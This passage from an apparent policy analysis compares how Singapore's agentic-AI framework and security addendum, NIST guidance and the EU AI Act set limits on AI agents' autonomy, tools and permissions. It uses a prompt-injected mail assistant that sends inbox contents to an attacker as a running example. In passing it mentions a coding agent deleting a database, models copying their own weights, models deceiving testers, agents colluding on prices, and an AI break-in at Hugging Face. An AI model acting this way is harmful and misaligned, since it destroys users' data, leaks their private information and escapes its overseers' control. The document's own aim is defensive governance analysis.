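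OWASP may have indirectly influenced the framework more than its footnotes show. IMDA says it adapted its account of risks in an agent's components from CSA's draft addendum, and CSA had organized at least some of its threats around OWASP's.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.5

The framework's main structure did not change between January and May. Baker McKenzie's summary of the original lists the same four areas, and MDDI's announcement already mentioned limits on agents' autonomy and on their access to tools and data. Another law firm's summary, Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes the same audience of organizations that build or buy agents.

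IMDA used feedback from more than 60 companies to write version 1.5. It added risk factors, including system complexity and the use of outside providers, and a discussion of how agents can fail together. For example, agents with conflicting goals might work against each other, or pricing agents at different companies might raise prices together without being told to collude. IMDA also added the measures for checking human reviewers and a process for reviewing changes to an agent after deployment.

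The May version's most important addition for bounded tool access is an overview of the types of control and how to choose among them. It explains the difference between access rules that the system enforces and safeguards that exist only in a prompt. Developers now have more help enforcing the limits that the January version recommended.

The new version also has 15 case studies, which make abstract advice easier to follow. Most come from organizations describing their own products and deployments, so they are better evidence that a practice is feasible than that it works.

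None of the listed changes turned a recommendation into a requirement or set a maximum level of autonomy. IMDA calls the framework a "living document" and still invites feedback, so a company that cites it in a policy or contract should specify the version.

### The Cyber Security Agency's addendum

CSA's addendum supplements its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. CSA opened a consultation on the draft on 22 October 2025 (CSA, 2025) and announced the final version on 17 June 2026 (*Securing Agentic AI*, 2026). The addendum is intended for "system owners", who are responsible for securing an AI system. The worked examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

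Baker McKenzie explains that the addendum covers cybersecurity threats to agents, but not fairness, transparency, AI safety in general, or criminals' use of AI. The two main risks it identifies are rogue actions, in which an agent carries out unintended or harmful tasks, and sensitive data disclosure, in which an attacker manipulates the agent into revealing information. Both occur when OWASP's mail assistant searches the inbox and sends the results to an attacker.

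A system owner first assesses how autonomous the system is. The owner then models the threats to its workflows, identifies the risks its capabilities create, and chooses controls. Baker McKenzie lists controls such as access controls, separate environments, checks on inputs and outputs, human oversight, and continuous logging. A company that rents an agent from a software vendor can use the same analysis to decide what to ask the vendor for.

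The addendum includes taint tracing, a technique that follows untrusted data through a system. In the mail assistant, an incoming message from a stranger is "tainted". Once the model has read it, any request the model writes may be tainted too, including one to send mail. Tracing this path shows the owner that a control belongs between the model and the send function. It also helps the owner assess an agent's tools together instead of one at a time.

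GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework takes a related approach, grouping an agent's risks by its components, design and capabilities and linking them to technical controls. According to Baker McKenzie, CSA's additional controls address risks from the same three sources. IMDA's own sample controls include denying agents write access to tables in sensitive databases unless strictly required, and connecting them only to trusted MCP servers. IMDA refers readers to the GovTech and CSA documents for fuller lists. Singapore's agencies therefore borrowed from one another as well as from outside practitioners.

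CSA's draft explicitly uses OWASP's work. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG) discusses how the draft treats "OWASP threat T10", overwhelming the human in the loop, in its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025). OWASP's *Agentic AI* document numbers the threat T10, so the draft is graded "named source" for this threat. The draft cannot have borrowed from OWASP's published Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which came out in December, after the consultation opened.

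### What the consultation changed

AmChamSG supported the draft and welcomed its voluntary status, but found some of the advice hard to apply. It asked how companies could trace tainted data without building expensive new systems, and what "adequate" human oversight means when a decision is irreversible or an agent acts very quickly. The second question is reasonable, since two companies could follow the advice and end up with very different levels of review. AmChamSG also asked CSA to refer to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and preferred existing security certifications to new requirements for agents.

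The security company CrowdStrike (2025) asked for more technical detail. It wanted logs to record which agent called which tool, through which connection, at what level of autonomy and with whose approval. It also recommended a registry of trusted MCP servers and a model design for higher-risk systems. Such logs would make it much easier to check whether agents stayed within their limits, because an auditor could compare what an agent did with what its owner had authorized.

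It is unclear how far CSA acted on these requests. When it announced the final version, CSA thanked industry, government and international partners collectively, without naming them or listing any changes. Baker McKenzie advises organizations to keep reconsidering whether their controls, including human oversight, "remain adequate". This suggests that the judgment AmChamSG asked about still rests largely with each organization. The addendum remained voluntary, as AmChamSG had hoped.

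### Legal status

Neither document sets a binding criterion for agents. Baker McKenzie describes the addendum's measures as voluntary and notes that they may not suit every organization. Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says compliance with IMDA's framework is also voluntary, but that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

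IMDA's statement that organizations and people "remain accountable" refers to duties they already have under general law and adds no new ones. If an agent leaks customers' data, a company may be liable whether or not it followed IMDA's advice, and IMDA does not offer protection from liability to companies that did.

MDDI's press release sounds stricter than the framework. It refers to measures that organizations "need to put in place", while IMDA mostly writes that they "should" or "should consider" acting. Neither wording creates a duty, and the framework provides for no inspector or penalty. Some of the advice, such as the rule that users may not give an agent more rights than they have themselves, would be testable if a law or contract adopted it. IMDA encourages organizations to settle security and data protection obligations in their contracts with suppliers, and suppliers that accept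 such terms can be held to them. Banks also have to consider their supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which has addressed AI risk in its own guidelines.

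## NIST documents from the generative AI profile to controls for agents

While Singapore and the six cybersecurity agencies wrote new documents about agents, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly tried to fit agents into its existing work. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, does not regulate companies, so they may ignore its guidance. But federal law requires government departments to follow some NIST publications. A department that runs an AI agent may therefore have to follow an old NIST rule on access, but not NIST's newer documents on agents.

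### The Generative AI Profile of July 2024

Agents hardly appear in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. It accompanies a general framework of the same name from January 2023, and NIST intended both for voluntary use.

The profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, none of which corresponds to excessive agency. The twelve are information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenization; human-AI configuration (which includes trusting a system too much); information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and value chain and component integration (which concerns parts from third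 parties).

A search of the text confirms the gap.

| Search term | What it finds |
| --- | --- |
| "agents" | Chemical and biological agents, several times; "autonomous agents" once |
| "autonomy" | Nothing |
| "tools" | Mostly testing software, AI products and biological design tools; one suggestion to monitor which data and tools a system can reach, as part of assessing weapons risks |
| "permission" | The use of someone's likeness or voice without permission |
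| "least privilege" | Nothing |
| "plugins" | Two passages, on documenting the effects of third-party plugins and on reviewing them |
| "OWASP" | One link, in the passage on reviewing plugins |

NIST's generative AI profile mentions autonomous agents only once, in a list of security threats, between reverse engineering and model theft. It suggests no limits on the agents that an organization runs itself.

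The profile explains direct and indirect prompt injection, the attack that makes such limits necessary, and notes that researchers had already used the indirect kind to steal data and run malicious code. But the response it suggests is to test systems for the attack. A developer who followed the profile while building OWASP's mail assistant would try some injections and record the mail plugin in the impact documentation, but nothing in the profile would lead them to remove the send function. The profile often mentions human oversight, but this mostly means reviewing what a model writes or guarding against overreliance, and never approving an agent's actions.

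NIST also lists factors to consider when sorting systems into risk tiers, including dependencies on other IT systems and the possibility of malicious use. It does not list autonomy or reversibility, which Singapore later included in its own risk factors.

The project's scope partly explains this. The public working group that advised NIST covered only four subjects (governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing, and incident disclosure), and NIST left out risks that lacked evidence at the time. Lack of evidence is a less convincing reason in the case of agents, because the profile itself cites demonstrations of indirect prompt injection against applications connected to other systems.

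NIST links to OWASP to support a warning that plugins often have "inconsistent or insufficient access control". This resembles the entry on insecure plugin design in OWASP's LLM list (2023), which warns of "insufficient access control" in plugins. The grade for that category is "named source". NIST did not take up the next entry in the list, excessive agency.

### Agents in the 2025 taxonomy of attacks

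In March 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) updated NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI and added a section of less than a page on agents. Vassilev, who works at NIST, listed agents among the additions in a slide presentation about the new edition.

The taxonomy (AI 100-2) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It gives each kind of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. That attack appears under three goals, because planted text can make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or expose private information. Another entry, "compromising connected resources", comes closest to describing the mail assistant obeying an attacker.

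Excessive agency would not fit this scheme because it also covers harm from a model's own mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary, so they do not cover the incident at Replit in which a coding agent deleted a database.

The taxonomy also states that it has no force of law and creates neither a legal standard nor a legal defense. Its main influence is on other NIST work, which uses it as a shared vocabulary.

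### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that a security program should achieve, sorted into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile applies those outcomes to a particular setting. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), does this for AI. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

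According to National Law Review, the draft gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 and urges organizations to keep inventories that include their agents, the keys to their software connections, and the permissions of AI built into other products. An inventory doesn't restrict access by itself, but an organization that doesn't know what its agents can reach will struggle to remove the access they don't need.

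Commenters wanted much more about agents. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an online working session on 5 May, reports more than 1,400 comments on the draft and offers three ways to respond. NIST could add a separate section on agents, discuss them throughout the profile, or add material only to selected outcomes where agents make a real difference. NIST prefers the last option because it thinks a separate section would be harder to connect with the rest of the profile, and discussing agents throughout would make them too prominent in a document meant to be neutral about technology.

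That is a reasonable way to edit a framework, but it makes the profile harder to use as a standard for agents. A security team reviewing one purchasing agent would have to collect the relevant lines from across the profile, whereas Australia's manual has four controls under one heading.

The essay contains a long list of examples that the next draft might use. All three of OWASP's causes have a counterpart in it.

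| OWASP category | NIST's examples, May 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Excessive functionality | Agents work within approved tools, actions and execution boundaries |
| Excessive permissions | Agents get the minimum access required, for a limited time or with no standing privileges |
| Excessive autonomy | Policies set permitted levels of autonomy and define when a person must review an action, especially if it is high-impact, irreversible or high-risk |

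As in the joint guidance, an "approved" tool may still be unnecessary for the agent. NIST partly addresses this by suggesting periodic reviews of each agent's tools and permissions, which could reveal a trial extension that a developer forgot to disconnect. NIST also suggests a central policy with transaction limits. Two inspectors could agree on whether an agent had exceeded a limit, but the organization would choose the amount.

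NIST treats zero trust in much the same way, preferring to add material on it to selected outcomes. The relevant principles it names include least privilege, unique identities and access granted only when needed.

Some of the essay's names for threats, including goal hijack, tool misuse and memory poisoning, look like OWASP's. OWASP had used all three in its work on agents by December 2025. The essay's discussion of agents cites no source for them, so these threats are graded "shared wording". The limits in the table above are graded "same idea only". NIST wrote the essay for a meeting held four days after the joint guidance came out, and the two contain a good deal of similar advice. Copying is unlikely with so little time between them. By the spring of 2026 this advice was probably common among people who work on agent security.

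The essay has even less authority than a draft, because NIST offered its examples to start a discussion and was still asking which agent risks the profile had missed.

### Control overlays and the rule on least privilege

Special Publication 800-53 is a catalog of about a thousand security and privacy controls that produce the outcomes described in the Cybersecurity Framework. The count includes optional additions that NIST calls enhancements. An organization applies only some of them. It first rates a system as low, moderate or high impact, by how much damage a breach would do. It then starts from the baseline, the set of controls NIST recommends for that rating, and adjusts it.

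A control overlay adapts a set of security controls to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI. Two of them cover agents, one for systems with a single agent and the other for systems with several.

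#### What AC-6 requires

The control most relevant to agents is AC-6, "Least Privilege". It requires an organization to give users, and processes acting on behalf of users, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An AI agent that reads someone's mail is a process acting on behalf of a user, so AC-6 covers it as written. The moderate baseline also includes enhancements to AC-6, such as periodic reviews of privileges and logs of privileged functions.

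SP 800-53 has a separate control, CM-7 ("Least Functionality"), that requires organizations to configure systems to provide only essential capabilities. NIST thus distinguished unneeded functions from unneeded permissions long before OWASP did so for AI, which weakens the case that OWASP influenced any American document that makes the same distinction.

AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", corresponds more loosely to human approval. It requires two authorized people to approve certain actions. None of the baselines include it, so an organization has to choose to add it. An overlay for agents would need to specify whether the agent's own request can count as one of the two approvals. If it could, a single careless reviewer could let a bad payment through.

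#### How an overlay would adapt it

The only overlay content so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released for a workshop on 14 January. Predictive AI forecasts or classifies, and the outline's two cases are a system that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. The outline is nevertheless the best indication of what an overlay for agents would look like.

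To build each overlay, NIST matches the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, identifies the controls that an organization should already have under the moderate baseline, and then tailors controls to the use case. Because this method begins with attacks, the overlays could miss damage that agents cause without an attacker, unless NIST adds such cases from other sources.

In the outline, NIST works through eleven example controls, including AC-6 on least privilege, and names nearly 50 more candidates. Under AC-6, NIST recommends giving users, services, models and data pipelines only the access they need for their assigned functions. It states that least privilege applies to "non-human identities", such as AI agents. It also suggests giving automated components their own identities and restricting their accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

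The stated purpose of this version of AC-6, though, is to ensure that only authorized people can use the model, and the two attacks NIST lists for it are both forms of poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model or its training data. Like the agencies' 2024 guidance, it mainly protects the model. An overlay for agents would have to focus more on protecting other systems from the model.

NIST has not written that version, but its template shows what one might contain. The mail assistant's assigned task would be to summarize incoming messages. It would have its own identity and a login that can only read mail. The relevant attack would be indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015. A second control from the outline, SC-7(10), is meant to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data. NIST applies it there to information about the model and would need to extend it to the contents of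 the inbox.

Even a finished overlay might not add any requirements. For ten of the eleven example controls, including AC-6, NIST changes only the "discussion", the explanatory text that accompanies a control. For the other, on vulnerability scanning, it also suggests how often to scan. None of the examples changes what a control requires. If the overlay for agents follows this pattern, it will make it much clearer to engineers how the existing AC-6 requirement applies to an agent.

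#### Which overlays exist

NIST plans five volumes. It updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), on 20 October 2026.

| Planned volume | Subject | Form in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Outline with eleven example controls |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Proposed use case |
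| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Proposed use case |
| IR 8605D | Using single agents and groups of agents | Proposed use case |

The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it postponed the first two drafts to the third quarter, which ended in June, but in October the project page still had only the outline. The volume on agents is last in the planned order. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

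The overlays will also be optional for most readers. NIST says organizations can use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. The outline assumes that a system is moderate impact and already has the matching baseline of controls, though NIST asked for comments on that assumption. A small company without that baseline would have to put most of those controls in place before an overlay was much use.

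### The agent standards work of 2026

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced a program for agents, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. It supports industry-led standards, encourages open protocols that let agents work together, and funds research on agents' security and identity. Its aims include public confidence in agents, but also wide adoption and American dominance of the technology.

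The initiative relates to limits on agents mainly through its research on identity. A mail service can give an assistant fewer rights than its user only if it can distinguish the two. If the assistant logs in with the user's password, the service can't distinguish them, and the assistant gets the user's full access. If the assistant has a separate identity, the service can grant it read-only access and revoke that access without locking out the user. But identity does not determine how much access is appropriate, so an agent with its own verified identity can still have far too many permissions.

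NIST gathered opinions in the first months of 2026. A request for information on agent security closed on 9 March, and comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorization were due by 2 April. NIST also invited people to register for sector-specific listening sessions. These consultations can shape later guidance, but they set no requirements for developers. The guidelines that NIST plans to produce are also voluntary and are meant to inform standards that industry will write.

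The working session on the Cyber AI Profile followed in May. In October, NIST renamed the overlay project and its proposed use cases because an executive order of 29 September had directed federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST left older documents unchanged, so anyone searching for its work on agents now needs both sets of terms. "SI" is a poor search term because SP 800-53 already uses it for its system and information integrity controls.

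### Practitioner phrases in NIST's texts

The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" in 2025 for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three, such as OWASP's mail assistant, into leaking private data.

Neither the trifecta phrase nor "excessive agency" appears in the Generative AI Profile, the January outline for predictive AI, or the May essay's discussion of agents. The Profile is older than the trifecta phrase. An article in Claw Times connected NIST's agent security work with the trifecta, but it credited the defenses it described to a commentary by FNN. Such articles can make a practitioner's phrase look like official language.

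NIST's examples from May address each part of the trifecta separately. They include keeping access to data to a minimum, treating all outside content as untrusted, and restricting network access. They omit the rule that makes the phrase useful, which is to avoid giving one agent all three parts of the trifecta. A developer could loosen each restriction a little for good reasons and end up with the dangerous combination.

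### How NIST text becomes compulsory for federal systems

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, including systems that contractors run on its behalf. National security systems follow separate rules.

SP 800-53 is voluntary for private companies but compulsory for federal agencies. Under a related statute, the Secretary of Commerce can make certain NIST standards, known as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), compulsory for agencies. One of them, FIPS 199, requires agencies to rate their systems by impact. Another, FIPS 200, sets minimum security requirements that agencies must meet with controls from SP 800-53. Agencies can adjust the controls if they document their reasons.

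This chain already applies to AI agents. A department that runs the mail assistant on a moderate-impact system must apply AC-6 to the assistant now, without waiting for an overlay.

| Question | AC-6, for an agent on a moderate-impact federal system |
| --- | --- |
| Who has to comply? | The federal agency, even if a contractor runs the system |
| Does the verb require it? | Yes, through FIPS 200 |
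| Can anyone test the agent against it? | Only after the agency has defined the agent's task |
| Who checks? | Security assessors, the official who authorizes the system, and the agency's inspector general |
| What legal consequence follows a breach? | The official can refuse or withdraw permission to operate the system; FISMA sets no fine |

AC-6 comes closer to a binding criterion for agents than anything in the guidance from Singapore or the cybersecurity agencies. Like the UK Code's provision on permissions, it is not fully testable because the organization itself describes the task. Once the organization states in its security plan that the assistant only summarizes mail, an assessor can try to send a message from the assistant's account and record a failure if it goes out. AC-6 is also missing from the low-impact baseline, so whether it applies depends on the system's impact rating.

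Most of NIST's other texts are outside this chain. The Generative AI Profile, the attack taxonomy and the Cyber AI Profile are neither FIPS nor part of the SP 800 series. NIST plans to publish the overlays as interagency reports, which federal policy requires agencies to apply only where the Office of Management and Budget directs them to. A department could still adopt the overlay for agents as its own rule, and its assessors would then check systems against it.

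FISMA does not apply to a company that uses an agent for its own business. But a company that runs systems for the government may have to meet the same controls under its contract, and federal purchasing terms can add others.

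## The EU code of practice and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds private companies directly, whereas NIST's rule on least privilege binds federal agencies and, through contracts, some of their suppliers. Regulators can fine companies that break the Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages.

None of the AI Act's rules are specifically about AI agents. The European Commission's FAQ answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing categories cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, and usually counts as an AI system too. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A company that trains a very powerful model has to assess its risks, while a company that builds a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, will have to meet requirements on human oversight and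 cybersecurity. A developer who connects someone else's model to a mailbox may have neither set of duties, even though they decide which tools the agent gets.

### How the Act and the code fit together

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most capable models could do serious harm on a large scale. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

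The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, led the drafting of that chapter.

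Signing the code is voluntary. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

Signatories do not get the presumption of conformity that comes with following a standard cited in the Official Journal. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could find that a company had followed the code but still broken the Act.

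The duties on models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

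Article 55 therefore binds an identified party in mandatory language, with an enforcer and a penalty. It requires the company to assess and mitigate risks but sets no testable condition on what an agent may do, so any limit on autonomy or tools would have to come from the code or from the company itself.

### Autonomy, tools and oversight in the code

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory identifies the systemic risks from its model, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it has to reduce them before proceeding. Autonomy, tool access and human oversight come up at several stages.

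| Subject | As a source of risk | In evaluation | In mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | The ability to operate autonomously and plan far ahead; the degree of autonomy | Tests match the expected use of the model, including the software around it | Techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents are an example, but there is no limit on autonomy |
| Tools | The ability to use tools or operate a computer; access to tools, computing power and physical systems | Testers give the model equivalent tool access | No limit on tools, though adding some can require a new assessment |
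| Human oversight | The level of oversight; the ability to evade it | Tests minimize the risk that the model deceives the testers | No requirement that a person approve an agent's actions |

Samwald and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its "affordances", which include the tools and other resources available to it. Practitioners rely on much the same distinction when they limit permissions, because a model that is able to use a mail tool cannot send email unless it has one. OWASP's categories concern excess, whereas the code treats tool access as a possible source of risk whether or not the agent's task requires it. The signatory only has to take that access into account.

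The evaluation rules are more demanding. A signatory must test its model with the kinds of tools it expects people to connect, including any it knows are already used with similar models. This prevents a company from testing a model only as a chatbot and then selling it to run an agent with a browser and a shell. The test must also match what a malicious user could get out of the model. A provider that tested its model without tools could seriously underestimate the damage an attacker could do.

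Giving a model new tools can also create new duties for its provider. Before releasing a model, each signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification, and Samwald and colleagues give "access to additional tools" as an example. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market. A signatory adding a payment tool to its model might therefore have to delay the launch.

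That is the closest the chapter comes to bounded tool access. It requires the provider to assess the tool before launch but does not prevent the launch if the provider finds the risk acceptable. The provider also makes the initial judgment about whether the tool undermines its earlier justification.

The chapter's examples of safety mitigations include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse requests, and giving vetted users access first. For agents, the examples are identification for models, specialized communication protocols, and tools for monitoring incidents. These may help, but none would remove the mail assistant's send function or make the assistant ask before sending.

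The omission is partly due to the chapter's scope. Samwald and colleagues wrote for providers of models, not systems, and the developer of a system such as a mail assistant usually chooses its tools. But several signatories also sell agents, and they could restrict those agents' tools themselves. The chapter does require signatories to monitor their models inside their own products after release.

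The code also focuses on much larger harms than the theft of one inbox, which is too small to be a systemic risk. Every signatory has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A weakness that exposed millions of inboxes might qualify as a systemic risk, since the list of further risks to consider includes privacy, but the provider would have to identify it.

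A signatory can still set a testable limit for itself. It must write a safety framework that sets out measurable risk levels and the mitigations needed at each, and send it unredacted to the AI Office. In that framework, a company could promise never to let a model above a certain risk level run code outside a sandbox. The AI Office could then check whether the company kept that promise. But the code does not require such a promise, and a competitor could make a looser one.

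Some of the code's reporting rules are much more precise than its rules on agents. For example, a signatory has five days to make an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. That deadline could help the AI Office find out what agents did in cases like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but it would not restrict agents' actions.

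The chapter shows no sign of borrowing from OWASP. It does not mention OWASP, "excessive agency" or "least privilege", and it uses "excessive" only once, about staff taking too many risks. It does name a report by RAND, an American research organization, on securing model weights, so its drafters were willing to cite outside security work. The chapter's grade for tools and autonomy is "same idea only", which applies to its analysis of risk, not its remedies.

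### Access to the weights

The chapter's security rules are mostly meant to protect a model's weights from theft. Signatories must authorize only the "required software and persons" to reach unreleased weights through an interface, and must check those authorizations at least every six months. This requirement applies the principle of least privilege without using the term. Like the NSA's 2024 guidance, it protects the model from people and other software.

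But Samwald and colleagues also include AI models in the code's definition of "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The code requires signatories to protect against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, and names sandboxes as the measure. A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective.

The access rules therefore restrict both people and the model, but they restrict the model mainly to keep its weights from escaping. A sandbox built for that purpose may also stop an agent from attacking other systems, depending on which connections it blocks. It would do little to stop an agent from misusing legitimate access to a customer's mailbox.

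The requirement has two exceptions that make sense for preventing theft but not for preventing harm to others. A provider does not have to apply the security rules if a more capable model is already available for public download, or once it has published its own model's weights. Nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download, but an agent built on that model can still delete a database.

### Annex XIII

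The Act itself mentions autonomy and tools in its rules for deciding which models pose systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act as adopted presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent.

When deciding on such a designation, the Commission "shall take into account" the list in Annex XIII, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). The list includes the model's size, its training data, the computing power used to train it, its types of input and output, and its number of users. It also includes tests of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

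The heading calls these items "criteria", and "shall" makes the list sound like a set of requirements. The five questions give a different result.

| Question | Annex XIII on autonomy and tools |
| --- | --- |
| Who has to comply? | The European Commission |
| Does the verb require it? | Yes; the Commission has to consider the list |
| Can anyone test the agent against it? | No; it sets no level of autonomy and names no tools |
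| Who checks? | The EU courts, if a provider challenges a designation |
| What legal consequence follows a breach? | A court can annul the designation |
| Binding criterion for agents? | No; autonomy and tools are factors |

The result is nearly the same as for the invented licensing statute, and it leaves the Commission just as free to decide either way. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. Under Article 52.4, the Commission "may" designate a model but does not have to.

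Under this annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Lawmakers set no similar figure for autonomy or tools. The Commission could add detail, since Article 52.4 lets it specify and update the criteria without a new law. But a threshold for autonomy would only determine which providers had to carry out risk assessments. A provider above the threshold could keep its model as autonomous as before if it met its other duties.

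In its answer on agents, the European Commission says autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. This is consistent with calling them factors, because a factor can decide a close case. Providers have reason to take the statement seriously, but they cannot use it to work out how many tools would lead to a designation.

The phrase "the tools it has access to" is also hard to apply to a model rather than a finished agent. If anyone can download the model, its tools depend on who installs it. Even a model hosted by its provider might summarize email for one customer and make payments for another. The Commission would presumably have to consider typical or likely tools, and two officials could easily choose different ones.

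Annex XIII is weak evidence of uptake too. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added these during the negotiations and reached political agreement in December 2023, a few months after OWASP published its first list for LLM applications. They could therefore have read that list's entry on excessive agency, but not OWASP's later work on agents.

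The wording more likely comes from the Act's definition of an AI system as one that operates "with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had used in its own definition in 2019. The annex also uses autonomy and tools for a different purpose than OWASP does. OWASP treats surplus access as a fault that a developer should correct, while Annex XIII treats access to tools as a sign of how powerful a model is and recommends no change to it. The annex does not merit even the grade "same idea only" for excessive agency, because it mentions the same subject without adopting the category.

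### Human oversight and cybersecurity of high-risk systems

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are more direct. An AI system can be high-risk because it is used in areas such as hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. An agent that rejects job applicants would normally be high-risk, but OWASP's mail assistant would not. While preparing the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

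Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also help them recognize automation bias. Oversight must match the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy.

Most of the AI Act's oversight requirements concern whether a person can intervene. A company could build an agent that rejects applicants without anyone's approval, as long as someone competent could monitor it and override its decisions. An inspector could test whether the stop button works, but not whether the agent was "too autonomous" before anyone pressed it. Here too, the provider weighs the agent's level of autonomy when deciding how much oversight to design.

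Article 14 contains one clear limit on autonomy. With certain exceptions, nobody may act on an identification made by a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Two inspectors could agree on whether that had happened, the duty falls on identified companies and authorities, and regulators can impose fines. Once the rule applies, it will pass all five questions for such a system. Few AI agents do this kind of work. Still, the rule shows that lawmakers can write human approval into a statute as a testable condition, though they did not require even one person's approval before a hiring agent rejects an applicant.

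Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorized people to change their use, outputs or performance. The protective measures must suit the circumstances and risks. Where appropriate, they must address tampering with training data or pretrained components, inputs designed to cause errors, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

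Article 15 of the AI Act covers part of what worries practitioners. An attacker who plants instructions in a job application is trying to change the hiring agent's output, so the provider has to address the attack. But Article 15 does not limit the agent to the permissions it needs. Its cybersecurity paragraph deals with attackers, whereas excessive agency also includes damage from a model's own mistakes.

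The Commission's 2021 proposal included the stop button, the check by two people and the basic cybersecurity requirement two years before OWASP's LLM list existed, so neither article can have drawn on the list.

Articles 14 and 15 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which made the change, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles.

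The Commission had proposed a delay because the supporting standards and other guidance were late. The concern is reasonable, since "effective" oversight and "appropriate" security mean little to an engineer without more detail. But the delay leaves more than a year in which companies can deploy hiring agents without meeting either article. Other law, including data protection law, still applies.

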